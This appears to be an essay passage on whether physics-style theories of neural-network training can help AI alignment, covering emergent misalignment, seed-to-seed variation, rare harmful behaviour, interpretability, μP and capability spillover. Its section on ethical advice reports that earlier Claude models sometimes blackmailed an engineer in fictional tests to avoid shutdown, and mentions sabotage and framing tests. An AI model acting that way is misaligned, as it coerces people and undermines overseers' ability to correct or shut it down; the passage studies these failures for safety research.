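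Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later reproduced this in smaller models and found that a key direction in the weights rotated abruptly during fine-tuning. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), described the change with order parameters written in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned or how wordy it is. They had a language model score the answers at each stage of training, then calculated how much of the total change in the outputs each order parameter captured. They found that behaviour changed later than a peak in gradient size had suggested.

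This is a useful way to measure the change, especially since an auditor who watched only the gradient would get its timing wrong. In the binary perceptron, theorists calculate the free energy and derive from it where the jump occurs, but Arnold and Lörch measure their order parameters in a model that has already changed, and have no equation for how much harmful data causes the transition. The kernel of the original model might provide one. A good test would be whether it also predicts that the same code has no such effect when the user requests it for a class.

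### New predictions and new descriptions

Simon and colleagues want every major development in learning mechanics to include quantitative claims that simple experiments can check. By that standard, the theory of gradient starvation has one of the best records among the models here. Its equations led to a new training penalty that worked on photographs far outside the theory's assumptions. The theorem on subliminal learning also yields a risky prediction, that a trait can pass through any data if the models share starting weights, and experiments with noise images support it. The trade-off predicted by the reward model appeared in Bossfight, though engineers already knew that easier rewards can speed up learning and worsen the result.

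The weak-to-strong theories began as explanations of a known effect. Their limit of ε² is new, but testing it on language models would require a measure of error that matches the theory's. The work on shortcuts mostly explains a bias that experimenters had often seen, though LaBonte and Muthukumar add a threshold that researchers could look for in larger networks. The order parameters for emergent misalignment describe a known effect more precisely, but no theory had predicted that effect, and it surprised the researchers who found it.

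## Can a theory of averages say what objective a trained system pursues?

In the solvable models of failure, a theorist lists in advance the cues a network can rely on. A language model comes with no such list. Critics doubt that theories built on averages could ever supply one, or identify which item on it the model pursues. They have several arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Equal scores, different rules

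Networks from different training runs can have almost the same average score but use different rules to reach it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

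Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which matching words are misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

A theory could predict the standard score to within a percentage point without predicting whether a copy had learned grammar or just word-matching. The same problem arose in CoinRun, but here every run used the same data and pretrained model, so the rule a copy learned depended on chance.

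Physicists know this situation from magnets. When the spins in a magnet line up, which physicists call symmetry breaking, they are as likely to point up as down. The average magnetisation over many such magnets is therefore zero, although no single magnet's is close to zero. Physicists calculate how strong the magnetisation is in each of the two states and how likely each state is. A theory of training could do the same for the kinds of solution a network might reach.

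The BERT copies do seem to fall into separate states. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these 100 copies. Sorting them by score on the misleading pairs gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by basin, the connected region of low loss where each copy ended up.

This answers the objection in principle, but it gives an auditor only probabilities. If a theory predicted that 30% of runs end in word-matching, the auditor would still have to find out whether their model came from one of those runs. For BERT, that took a special test written by researchers who already suspected word-matching.

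### Gases and cracks

*Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan's 2026 response to Simon and colleagues, argues more generally that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone of auditing it rigorously.

One reader replied with a comparison from materials science. Very different collections of molecules all behave like a gas, but the load at which a piece of metal cracks can depend on the flaws in that particular piece. Statistical physics can help sort properties into these two kinds. The reader expects neural networks to lie on more of a spectrum, because so many things about them can vary.

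Researchers can do some of this sorting by retraining a model with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Among the BERT copies, the standard score varied by 1.2 percentage points, while accuracy on swapped sentences varied by 66.2 points, so the standard score is much more like the pressure of a gas.

Larger experiments have found many similarities between training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, and training mostly went the same way regardless of the seed. However, two of the nine new runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in the loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the predictions of these two finished models were unusually far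 from those of the others.

The broad internal layout of a model can also be reproducible. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how sensitive the parts of four small models were to different tokens. The maps had strikingly similar large-scale shapes, but they also differed in ways the researchers could not explain. Simon and colleagues caution that how similar two networks look inside depends on the measure used, and they list the choice of measure as an open problem.

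*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models throughout training. The models agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the", and least on rare words and content words. Their predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again, though the smallest models never completed this last phase.

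These studies measured predictions, skills and internal structure, so it is still unknown where objectives fall on the spectrum. If objectives vary from model to model, as the strength of metal varies from piece to piece, engineers will have to inspect each model, as airlines inspect each aircraft for cracks. Theory could then help mainly by showing that inspection is necessary.

Theories of fracture do exist, but they describe extremes. If each link in a chain has a 0.1% chance of breaking under some load, a chain of 1,000 links breaks 63% of the time, however strong the average link is. A model that answers millions of requests is in a similar position if one disastrous answer could do serious harm.

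### One token in a million

Rare behaviour hardly affects the loss. Suppose a model does something harmful on one token in a million, and that this raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the unit in which researchers usually measure the loss of a language model. A rise of 5 nats means that the model gave the correct token about 1/150 of the probability it would otherwise have given. The average loss then goes up by

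5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005

According to the corrected scaling formula, enlarging Chinchilla and its training data by 0.01% would lower the loss by about as much as the harmful act changes it. Marin's forecast for its largest model was very good, but an error of 0.2% on a loss of 2 is 0.004, or 800 times the effect of the harmful act. Training also does little to remove the act, because the act contributes almost nothing to the average gradient.

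This is a strong argument against using the loss to look for rare behaviour, but a weaker one against averages in general, because one can average over a different set of inputs. On the inputs that trigger the harmful act, the loss is 5 nats higher, which is easy to detect.

In a semiconductor, a rare ingredient can greatly change one property while hardly affecting another. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus barely changes the density of a crystal, but at room temperature it raises the conductivity more than a millionfold. Physicists can calculate this because they know that each phosphorus atom contributes one loosely held electron.

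They also have ways to estimate how often a rare event happens without waiting for it. Suppose a harmful act takes 20 steps, and the model takes each step with probability 0.5. The whole sequence then happens about once in a million attempts. If researchers make the model take each step with probability 0.9, they see the act in 12% of attempts. They then multiply that rate by (0.5/0.9)²⁰ to recover the true rate.

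Both replies require someone to name the act first. If nobody has thought of the act, an auditor does not know which inputs to average over or which steps to encourage. A proof of separation of scales would avoid this problem because it would cover everything left out of the description, but nobody has yet proved such a separation for a trained network.

### An order parameter for a goal

To predict a phase transition, physicists need to define the quantity that changes, such as a magnet's magnetisation or a student perceptron's overlap with its teacher. Nobody has defined a comparable quantity for a represented goal. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem, and a goal is presumably harder to define.

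In the coin-and-wall model, the coin's share of the score works as an order parameter for the behavioural kind of goal. The share was 0.1 with a fixed kernel and 0.53 after earlier training with coins alone. It can serve as an order parameter only because the model has just two candidate goals.

The gap may not be permanent. Physicists faced something similar with spin glasses, which are alloys with magnetic atoms in random places. When such an alloy cools, its spins freeze in directions that look random. The magnetisation stays at zero, so the usual order parameter misses the change completely. In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed a different one:

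q = (1/N) Σ mᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the average of spin i over time. Four spins with averages of 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 0.8 have a magnetisation of zero, but q is 0.64. At high temperatures the spins keep flipping, so every average is zero, which makes q zero too. We can therefore use q to tell that the spins have frozen without knowing the pattern they froze in.

Perhaps a similar method would work for goals. Researchers could train copies of an agent from different random seeds, put them in the same situations and measure how often they bring about the same outcome, without needing a list of possible goals. For example, a coin-seeking agent and a wall-seeking agent would agree on levels where the coin is by the wall and disagree on most others.

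The measured agreement would depend on the choice of situations, since the two agents in the example would agree perfectly on the original CoinRun levels. If every copy had learned the same wrong goal, they would agree everywhere. A measure of agreement can therefore reveal that goals differ between runs, but not what any of those goals are.

### Meaning and the theory of data

Simon and colleagues concede that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. They invite sceptics to write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using a photograph's pixel values. A formula for honesty would surely be harder to write.

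The objection is stronger for theories that depend on the data only through averages and pair correlations, because they cannot explain anything that a network learns from real photographs but could not learn from noise with the same averages and correlations.

However, a theory can account for a concept without containing a formula for it. The linear theory of semantic development has no definition of an animal, yet the distinction between animals and plants follows from its table of properties. The meaning comes from the data, so theorists seem to need a better description of data. Simon and colleagues ask for the smallest set of data statistics that could predict what a model learns.

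Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider this essential for alignment. They point out that most alignment methods, including training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model effectively learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. They compare AI engineers to chemical engineers, who adjust ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI engineers can hit a target loss this way, but unlike chemical engineers, they do not know in advance what other properties the model will have.

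The reader who wrote about gases and metal fatigue goes further, arguing that theories of the learning process are now good enough that their failure to explain advanced language models probably means the missing complexity is in the data. The reader admits that theories of data are still primitive. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

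Chan is not persuaded. It was clear by 2016 that the structure of the data matters, because experiments had shown that ordinary networks can fit random labels, which allow no generalisation. The learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Chan also asks why we should expect an adequate explanation to exist.

The BERT experiment supports Chan's point about the learner. All 100 copies had the same training data, but some learned a different rule from others, so nobody could have predicted from a theory of the data alone which rule a given copy would learn. Researchers might still have been able to use such a theory to identify the two rules in advance, and they would then have known what to test for.

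### Through interpretability to goals

Proponents of learning mechanics do not expect it to explain a system's goals directly. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The physics would support the biology, which would connect the physics to the psychology.

Interpretability researchers often assume that a mechanism sits in a particular part of the network, that it matters for only a small share of inputs, and that complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could support their work partly by showing when these assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues also hope that it would explain why mechanisms form at all, much as evolution explains the parts of an organism.

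Interpretability could use firmer foundations. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of similar false positives in AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

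Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Physics-style theory already provides one, the NTK limit, which predicts what a probe would find in a network that had learned no features. If a probe finds no more than that in a real network, it has not found anything that training produced.

The biology is currently the weakest part of this route. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and in the past year the team has moved towards safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

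Both teams are still interested in what goes on inside models. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team has had more success in translating internal activity into text, though it does not yet consider this reliable enough as a main line of defence. If such translations become good enough, researchers could learn about a model's goals without a complete account of its mechanisms. Physics-style theories would then have less to contribute, except perhaps in checking whether the translations are accurate.

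Others are more optimistic about the biology. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that an early image network misled researchers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, and many people concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that network's architecture. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, and he believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

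He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, interpretability is a much more promising route, although knowing what each neuron responds to would still not tell us what objective the network as a whole pursues. Learning mechanics could also help settle the dispute, because whether training combines unrelated concepts in one neuron is a question about the statistics of neurons, which these theories are good at.

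### Ethical advice and a test for theory

A recent result from Anthropic gives theorists a definite target. Earlier Claude models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

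| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the tests, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only comments. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on test-like cases brought no improvement.

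The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully predict how their methods will work in new settings.

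Could any physics-style theory have predicted this? A short calculation accounts for the disappointing second row. Its training answers were ones of the kind the model already gave, with the bad ones filtered out. If P is the probability that the model behaves well, the average gradient from such data is, at the start of training, exactly

∇ ln P

The data therefore push only on the tendency to behave well in cases of this type, and the push weakens as P approaches 1. If the model already behaved well in 78% of those cases, the push on the log-odds was 22% as strong as it would have been for a model that nearly always misbehaved.

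The coin-and-wall model can reproduce the difference in carry-over. Let v measure the ethical values at stake in a situation, and let s be 1 if the situation has the surface features of the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose v is 1 everywhere, the correct score is 1, and the kernel is

K = v v′ + 9 s s′

Training on test-like cases gives the score 0.1v + 0.9s, which is 1 on the tests but only 0.1 in the audit, where s is 0. Training on advice gives the score v, which is 1 on both. From the test-like data, the network mostly learns to behave well in situations that look like tests.

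But this model gets the speed wrong. The test-like cases have a kernel value of 10 with one another and the advice has a value of 1 with them, so test-like training should improve the test results ten times as fast. In the experiment, the advice needed far less data. Assuming that the advice expresses the relevant values about 17 times as strongly as the tests do would repair the model. But that number is chosen to fit the results, and a theory this flexible could have fitted the opposite outcome too.

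To make a real prediction, theorists would have to measure the kernel before fine-tuning. They could take gradients from the original model, calculate how strongly each set of training data should affect each part of the audit, and publish a ranking of the data sets. This ranking should be more accurate than the guesses of experienced engineers and than a ranking based on how similar the texts look, which would have favoured the test-like cases.

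Such a test would need several runs for each data set. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. The ranking would also have to identify training that does not carry over to other contexts. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

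No published theory seems to have made a forecast of this kind. A theory of averages could make one if goals are defined by behaviour, since the audit results are ordinary averages. The forecast would not show what the model represents internally, because two models could misbehave at the same low rate for different reasons.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding that theorists could also try to predict. After pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning, models were trained on documents discussing how they should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. Even a network in the NTK limit could show some difference, because fine-tuning only adds a correction to what the network already computed, and the documents' effects can survive in situations unlike the fine-tuning data. But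 the documents would leave the kernel unchanged, so they could not alter which situations the network treats as similar. In the feature-learning theories, the documents can change the kernel, and earlier training shifted the goal this way in the coin-and-wall model. Measuring both models' kernels just before fine-tuning would show whether the documents had changed them. Neither kind of theory can yet predict which values a given set of documents will produce.

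## Has this theory changed practice, and does it help capabilities more than alignment?

Engineers already use some results from this theory to train large models, though theorists cannot yet predict which values a model will learn. The best-known result is the maximal-update parametrisation (μP), which came from studying infinitely wide networks. It makes training cheaper and lowers the loss. Its benefit to alignment is much less clear, and some people worry that this kind of theory mainly helps companies build more capable systems sooner.

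### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Before a training run, engineers choose the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and many other settings, which they call hyperparameters. A poor choice can ruin the run, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that developers can typically train a model only once at the largest scale. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022):

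1. Set up the large model according to μP.
2. Build a much smaller version and try many settings on it.
3. Use the best settings for the large model, without tuning it at all.

The rules of μP convert the settings from one width to another. When engineers use Adam to train a large model that is 16 times as wide as the small one, they divide the learning rate for the middle and output weights by 16 and keep the learning rate for the input weights the same.

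| Large model | Small model | Cost of tuning | Loss, original settings | Loss, transferred settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | One full training run of BERT-large | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of the large model's training | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For BERT, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on the small model. Training failed when they copied settings to the large model without μP. The GPT-3 result looks even better because the 6.7-billion-parameter model did about as well as OpenAI's original 13-billion-parameter model.

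The GPT-3 comparison has two flaws, which the researchers disclose. They retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention. They also ran the μP model at higher numerical precision, because it kept failing at the baseline's lower precision. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from μP. A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is fairer, because both methods used the same amount of compute and the researchers repeated the whole search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning.

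The two models share their best settings but behave quite differently, which is why the large one is worth training. Yang and colleagues suggest that as width increases, the function a network computes stabilises much more slowly than its best settings do. If so, engineers can use small models to work out how to train a large model, but not to predict how it will behave.

### Adding layers

The original procedure was less reliable when engineers changed the number of layers. Theorists disagreed about whether to divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers L or by √L. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't be lazy*, 2025) compared the two rules in transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that only division by L kept the best learning rate stable across depths. They call the resulting set of rules CompleteP.

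The same arithmetic that separates the NTK limit from the mean-field limit explains part of the difference. Suppose 100 layers together have to change the signal by 1. Dividing each layer's contribution by √100 = 10 means each layer's output has to change by only 0.1, so the layer can stay close to its linear approximation. Dividing by 100 instead means each output has to change by 1, so the layer has to learn features.

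At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each model had its best shape, and 34.4% less when the models were unusually deep, at 179 layers. CompleteP also makes narrow, deep models more competitive, which could suit some hardware. But with a more realistic amount of training data, all the models became much less sensitive to the learning rate, so stable tuning mattered less than in the first experiments.

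### Where the rules fail

Weight decay is one of the most important ways modern training departs from the theory. In AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. If μP divides the learning rate by 16, it also weakens the shrinking 16-fold, unless engineers raise the decay strength to compensate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that learning rates transfer in longer runs because of this compensation, which overrides μP's own scaling of the steps. μP assumes that training steps line up with a layer's signals in a particular way, and this assumption can fail when each step uses a lot of data relative to the network's width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP helps mainly early in training unless engineers adjust weight decay.

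μP can make the best learning rate more consistent across model sizes without improving the models' performance. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested μP on models of user behaviour with up to about 500 million parameters. Across four sizes, the best learning rate varied by a factor of 2 with μP and a factor of 5 without it, but the models without μP had lower loss at every size.

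Theorists also need new derivations as architectures change. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the rules to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values to save memory. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended CompleteP to cover the amount of data per step and the length of training, and corrected a mistake in one of its formulas. Engineers need to test such rules before using them for an expensive run.

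### Use by companies

Public evidence that the largest companies use μP is indirect. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* notes that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it was trained with μP, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. The paper also mentions MetaP, a technique used for Llama 4. Meta says settings chosen with MetaP carry over well to models with different widths, depths, batch sizes and amounts of training data. Jamie Simon, a research fellow at the AI company Imbue, said in a 2026 interview with Imbue that developers used μTransfer a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it now shapes how people think about scaling. No company seems to have published how much it saved.

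Scaling laws have had a larger documented effect, but researchers measured them before anyone could derive them. Training a model with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, close to what some laboratories did before 2022, takes the same computation as training Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. The corrected formula in the section on scaling laws gives a loss of 1.991 for the larger model and 1.974 for Chinchilla. A smaller model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data could reach 1.991 with about 53% of the computation. That saving of about 47% is roughly four times CompleteP's 11.8%, and it required a good curve fit but no theory of why the curve has that shape.

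### Muon and what it does to fine-tuning

Theory has also influenced optimisers such as Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Moonshot AI used a version of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The gradient for a layer's weights is a table of numbers that can be split into modes of different strengths, like the correlation table of a deep linear network. If two modes have strengths 3 and 1, an ordinary gradient step moves the weights three times as far along the first as along the second. Muon moves them about equally far along both, which should help the network learn weak patterns sooner.

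*HTMuon* (2026) reports that Muon's perplexity was 3.4 points lower than Adam's for a model with 60 million parameters and 1.1 points lower than AdamW's for one with 135 million, but both models are small. Simon and colleagues list what makes a good optimiser as an open problem, so the idea behind Muon does not yet fully explain its success.

The choice of optimiser may matter for alignment, since companies do most alignment training by fine-tuning. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found that fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon gives worse results, apparently because it disrupts what the model learned in pretraining. The damage was smaller with LoRA, which restricts how much fine-tuning can change the weights.

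*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared how well models learned new tasks without forgetting old ones. Models pretrained with Muon did better than those pretrained with AdamW when there was little pretraining data, but worse when there was more. The reversal came earlier in larger models. An engineer who picks an optimiser only for its pretraining loss could therefore unintentionally change how much later alignment training harms the model's other abilities.

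### Tracing behaviour to training data

The neural tangent kernel could help with oversight more directly, because in a kernel method one can calculate how the output would change if a training example were missing. Suppose a model has learned from two examples, both with the correct answer 1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and a new input has values of 0.8 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The model outputs 0.87 on the new input. It would output 0.50 without the first example and 0.80 without the second, so the first affects this output much more.

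This is data attribution. Sung Min Park and colleagues at MIT applied it to real networks in 2023 with a method called TRAK, which computes a kernel from the gradients of trained models and compresses it to save memory. They tested TRAK by removing training examples, retraining the network and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. With a handful of trained models, TRAK predicted these changes about as well as earlier methods that needed thousands, though its predictions were far from perfect.

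Another test of TRAK was to find the training sentences that had taught a language model a particular fact. A simple keyword search was better than TRAK at finding sentences that stated the fact. But removing the sentences TRAK chose did more damage to the model's answers, which suggests that a model can depend on text that looks less relevant to a human reader.

An auditor could use such a tool to look for the data behind a harmful behaviour. Daniel Kunin said in the interview with Imbue that he also expects attribution to matter for regulation and copyright disputes. But the auditor must already have found the behaviour, and a list of influential texts does not show what objective the model learned from them.

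The same method that finds which data caused a bad answer can also make models more capable. In 2024 Logan Engstrom, Axel Feldmann and Aleksander Madry used attribution to select pretraining text that would improve a language model's performance on chosen tasks. They reported that their selection improved performance about as much as doubling the computation would.

### Chan's review and his second thoughts

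Lawrence Chan's *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), a review of the learning mechanics paper, was sceptical of such achievements. He wrote that the field had produced little of practical use and had mostly explained results that people already knew. He made an exception for μP, but thought that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had also told him that the academic theories were not useful for large language models. This is hard to reconcile with Simon's account, unless engineers are so used to the rules that they no longer think of them as theory.

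Chan gave a counterexample from interpretability. Toy models of how networks store more features than they have neurons inspired sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading lab has used in production. He considers this more useful than all of deep learning theory, although it needed much less mathematics.

A few days later Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had credited μP to the brilliance of one person, Greg Yang, and overlooked the earlier work on random networks behind it. Chan now accepts that at least one tradition in the field has progressed cumulatively and made predictions that held up in practice, and he recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers. But he still thinks theorists are far from explaining why large networks generalise or which features they learn. He did not withdraw his claim that the field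 offers no hope of auditing a particular network, and in the comments he agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety.

Simon and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They argue that a major science usually takes decades to develop, and that large models have only recently given theorists enough to measure. They also defend "local theories", which describe one part of the system well enough to be useful even though nobody can explain the whole. The history of μP supports them on this point. But so far the practical successes of local theories have nearly all concerned the cost and quality of training, and it is unclear whether these theories will ever add up to something useful for alignment.

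### Who gains from a better theory?

This imbalance raises the problem of capability spillover, in which research meant for safety makes AI systems stronger or cheaper. A company that learns a better rule for the learning rate can apply it immediately and see from the loss within hours whether it works. Someone who wanted to make a model safer with the same theory would have to connect it to the model's behaviour in new situations, show that the connection holds, and persuade the company to act on it. Kunin, a proponent, told Imbue that predicting scaling exponents in advance would be a huge win for building more powerful systems.

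If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, a saving of 11.8% lets developers reach a given loss about a month sooner, and the better balance of parameters and data lets them reach it about five months sooner. These gains are real but small compared with the gains from spending more.

One reply is that engineers would have found such gains anyway. OpenAI was already using lower learning rates for larger models when it trained GPT-3 in 2020, before μP existed. But trial and error might not have led to the same settings. When the 6.7-billion-parameter model kept failing at low precision, engineers would normally have changed its settings. Yang and colleagues instead kept the settings and raised the precision, and they doubt that anyone would have found those settings without a theory to justify keeping them. And if a theory only leads to what engineers would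 soon have found anyway, it deserves little credit for its benefits either.

Another reply is that prediction helps safety too. Safety researchers with small budgets can use μP to make a small model a better proxy for a large one, and a reliable forecast makes unexpected results easier to notice. But being able to predict good training settings does not let researchers predict how a model will behave. Yang and colleagues also warn that μP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small data sets, which alignment training often involves.

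Some people argue that a theory too remote from real systems to help alignment is also too remote to do harm. This is plausible for the derivation of modular addition, which has no obvious effect on training costs. The argument fails for μP, which has little to do with a model's goals but directly helps lower its loss.

### Murfet and Hendrycks on the trade-off

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, said in AXRP's 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that whether theory helps capabilities more than alignment depends on what limits AI progress. If AI can become dangerous without any deep new insight, a little more theory makes hardly any difference to capabilities, while alignment may need it badly. If progress stalls until someone understands learning much better, the same theory could remove the obstacle, for instance by suggesting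 better architectures.

Murfet inclined towards the first view because deep learning had advanced with almost no theory, and he suspected that alignment was a different kind of problem. He said it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. But he was very uncertain, since a single theoretical breakthrough can suddenly explain many things. He would reconsider if capabilities plateaued or if experiments alone began to solve the core problems of alignment.

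His argument is reasonable for singular learning theory, but it does not justify every project in the field. Even if capabilities will advance without theory, a researcher can still choose between improving a learning-rate rule and studying how training data shape behaviour. Murfet says his group already tries to favour directions with a good balance between alignment and capabilities.

Dan Hendrycks and a co-author made such choices more systematic in a 2022 essay by examining safety topics one by one for side effects on capabilities. They prefer research on honesty, which means that a model says what it believes, to research on truthfulness, which also rewards a model for knowing more. They consider resistance to deliberately misleading inputs a fairly safe topic, because almost none of the methods for image models improve ordinary accuracy. Even honesty research might make a model more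 capable, if a good lie detector uncovered hidden knowledge.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues tested this concern by measuring how closely language models' scores on safety benchmarks tracked their general capabilities. On many benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a company could appear to make progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

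The same check should apply to physics-style theories. A forecast that larger models will make fewer harmful mistakes might only be another way of saying that their loss is lower. A forecast of which fine-tuning data will make one model behave well in new situations would pass more easily, because all the fine-tuned versions start with the same abilities. Most of the theory companies use today wasn't designed to pass this check.

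### When AI does the theory

Simon and colleagues also considered whether AI would understand itself before people do. In April 2026 they thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expected breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. Chan found this the weakest of their replies. AI systems have since proved major theorems, which makes it look less certain that the breakthroughs will involve human scientists.

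Much of learning theory is well suited to such AI systems. Physicists have many formulas that agree with simulations but rest on unproved steps, and AI might supply the missing proofs. It could also test a new optimiser or scaling rule on small models within hours. Other questions, such as whether the Discretization Hypothesis is true or whether a network represents a goal, are harder to give to AI because nobody has stated them precisely.

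AI-produced theory could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment. An AI system can pursue "reach this loss with less computation" and check its own progress because the target is clear, but "find out what this model is trying to do" gives it no such target. People who want AI-produced theory to help alignment may therefore do the most good by defining quantities that AI systems could predict or bound.

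One candidate is the limit that Greenspan and colleagues want on how much a network's ignored parts can affect a safety measure. AI might make it practical to prove such a limit for an individual network, and a proof checker would mean people didn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This is relevant to Simon and colleagues' other point that people need a theory they can understand unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves. The checker can confirm that the limit follows from the assumptions, but people would still have to decide whether the assumptions describe the real network and whether the safety measure covers the harm they fear.
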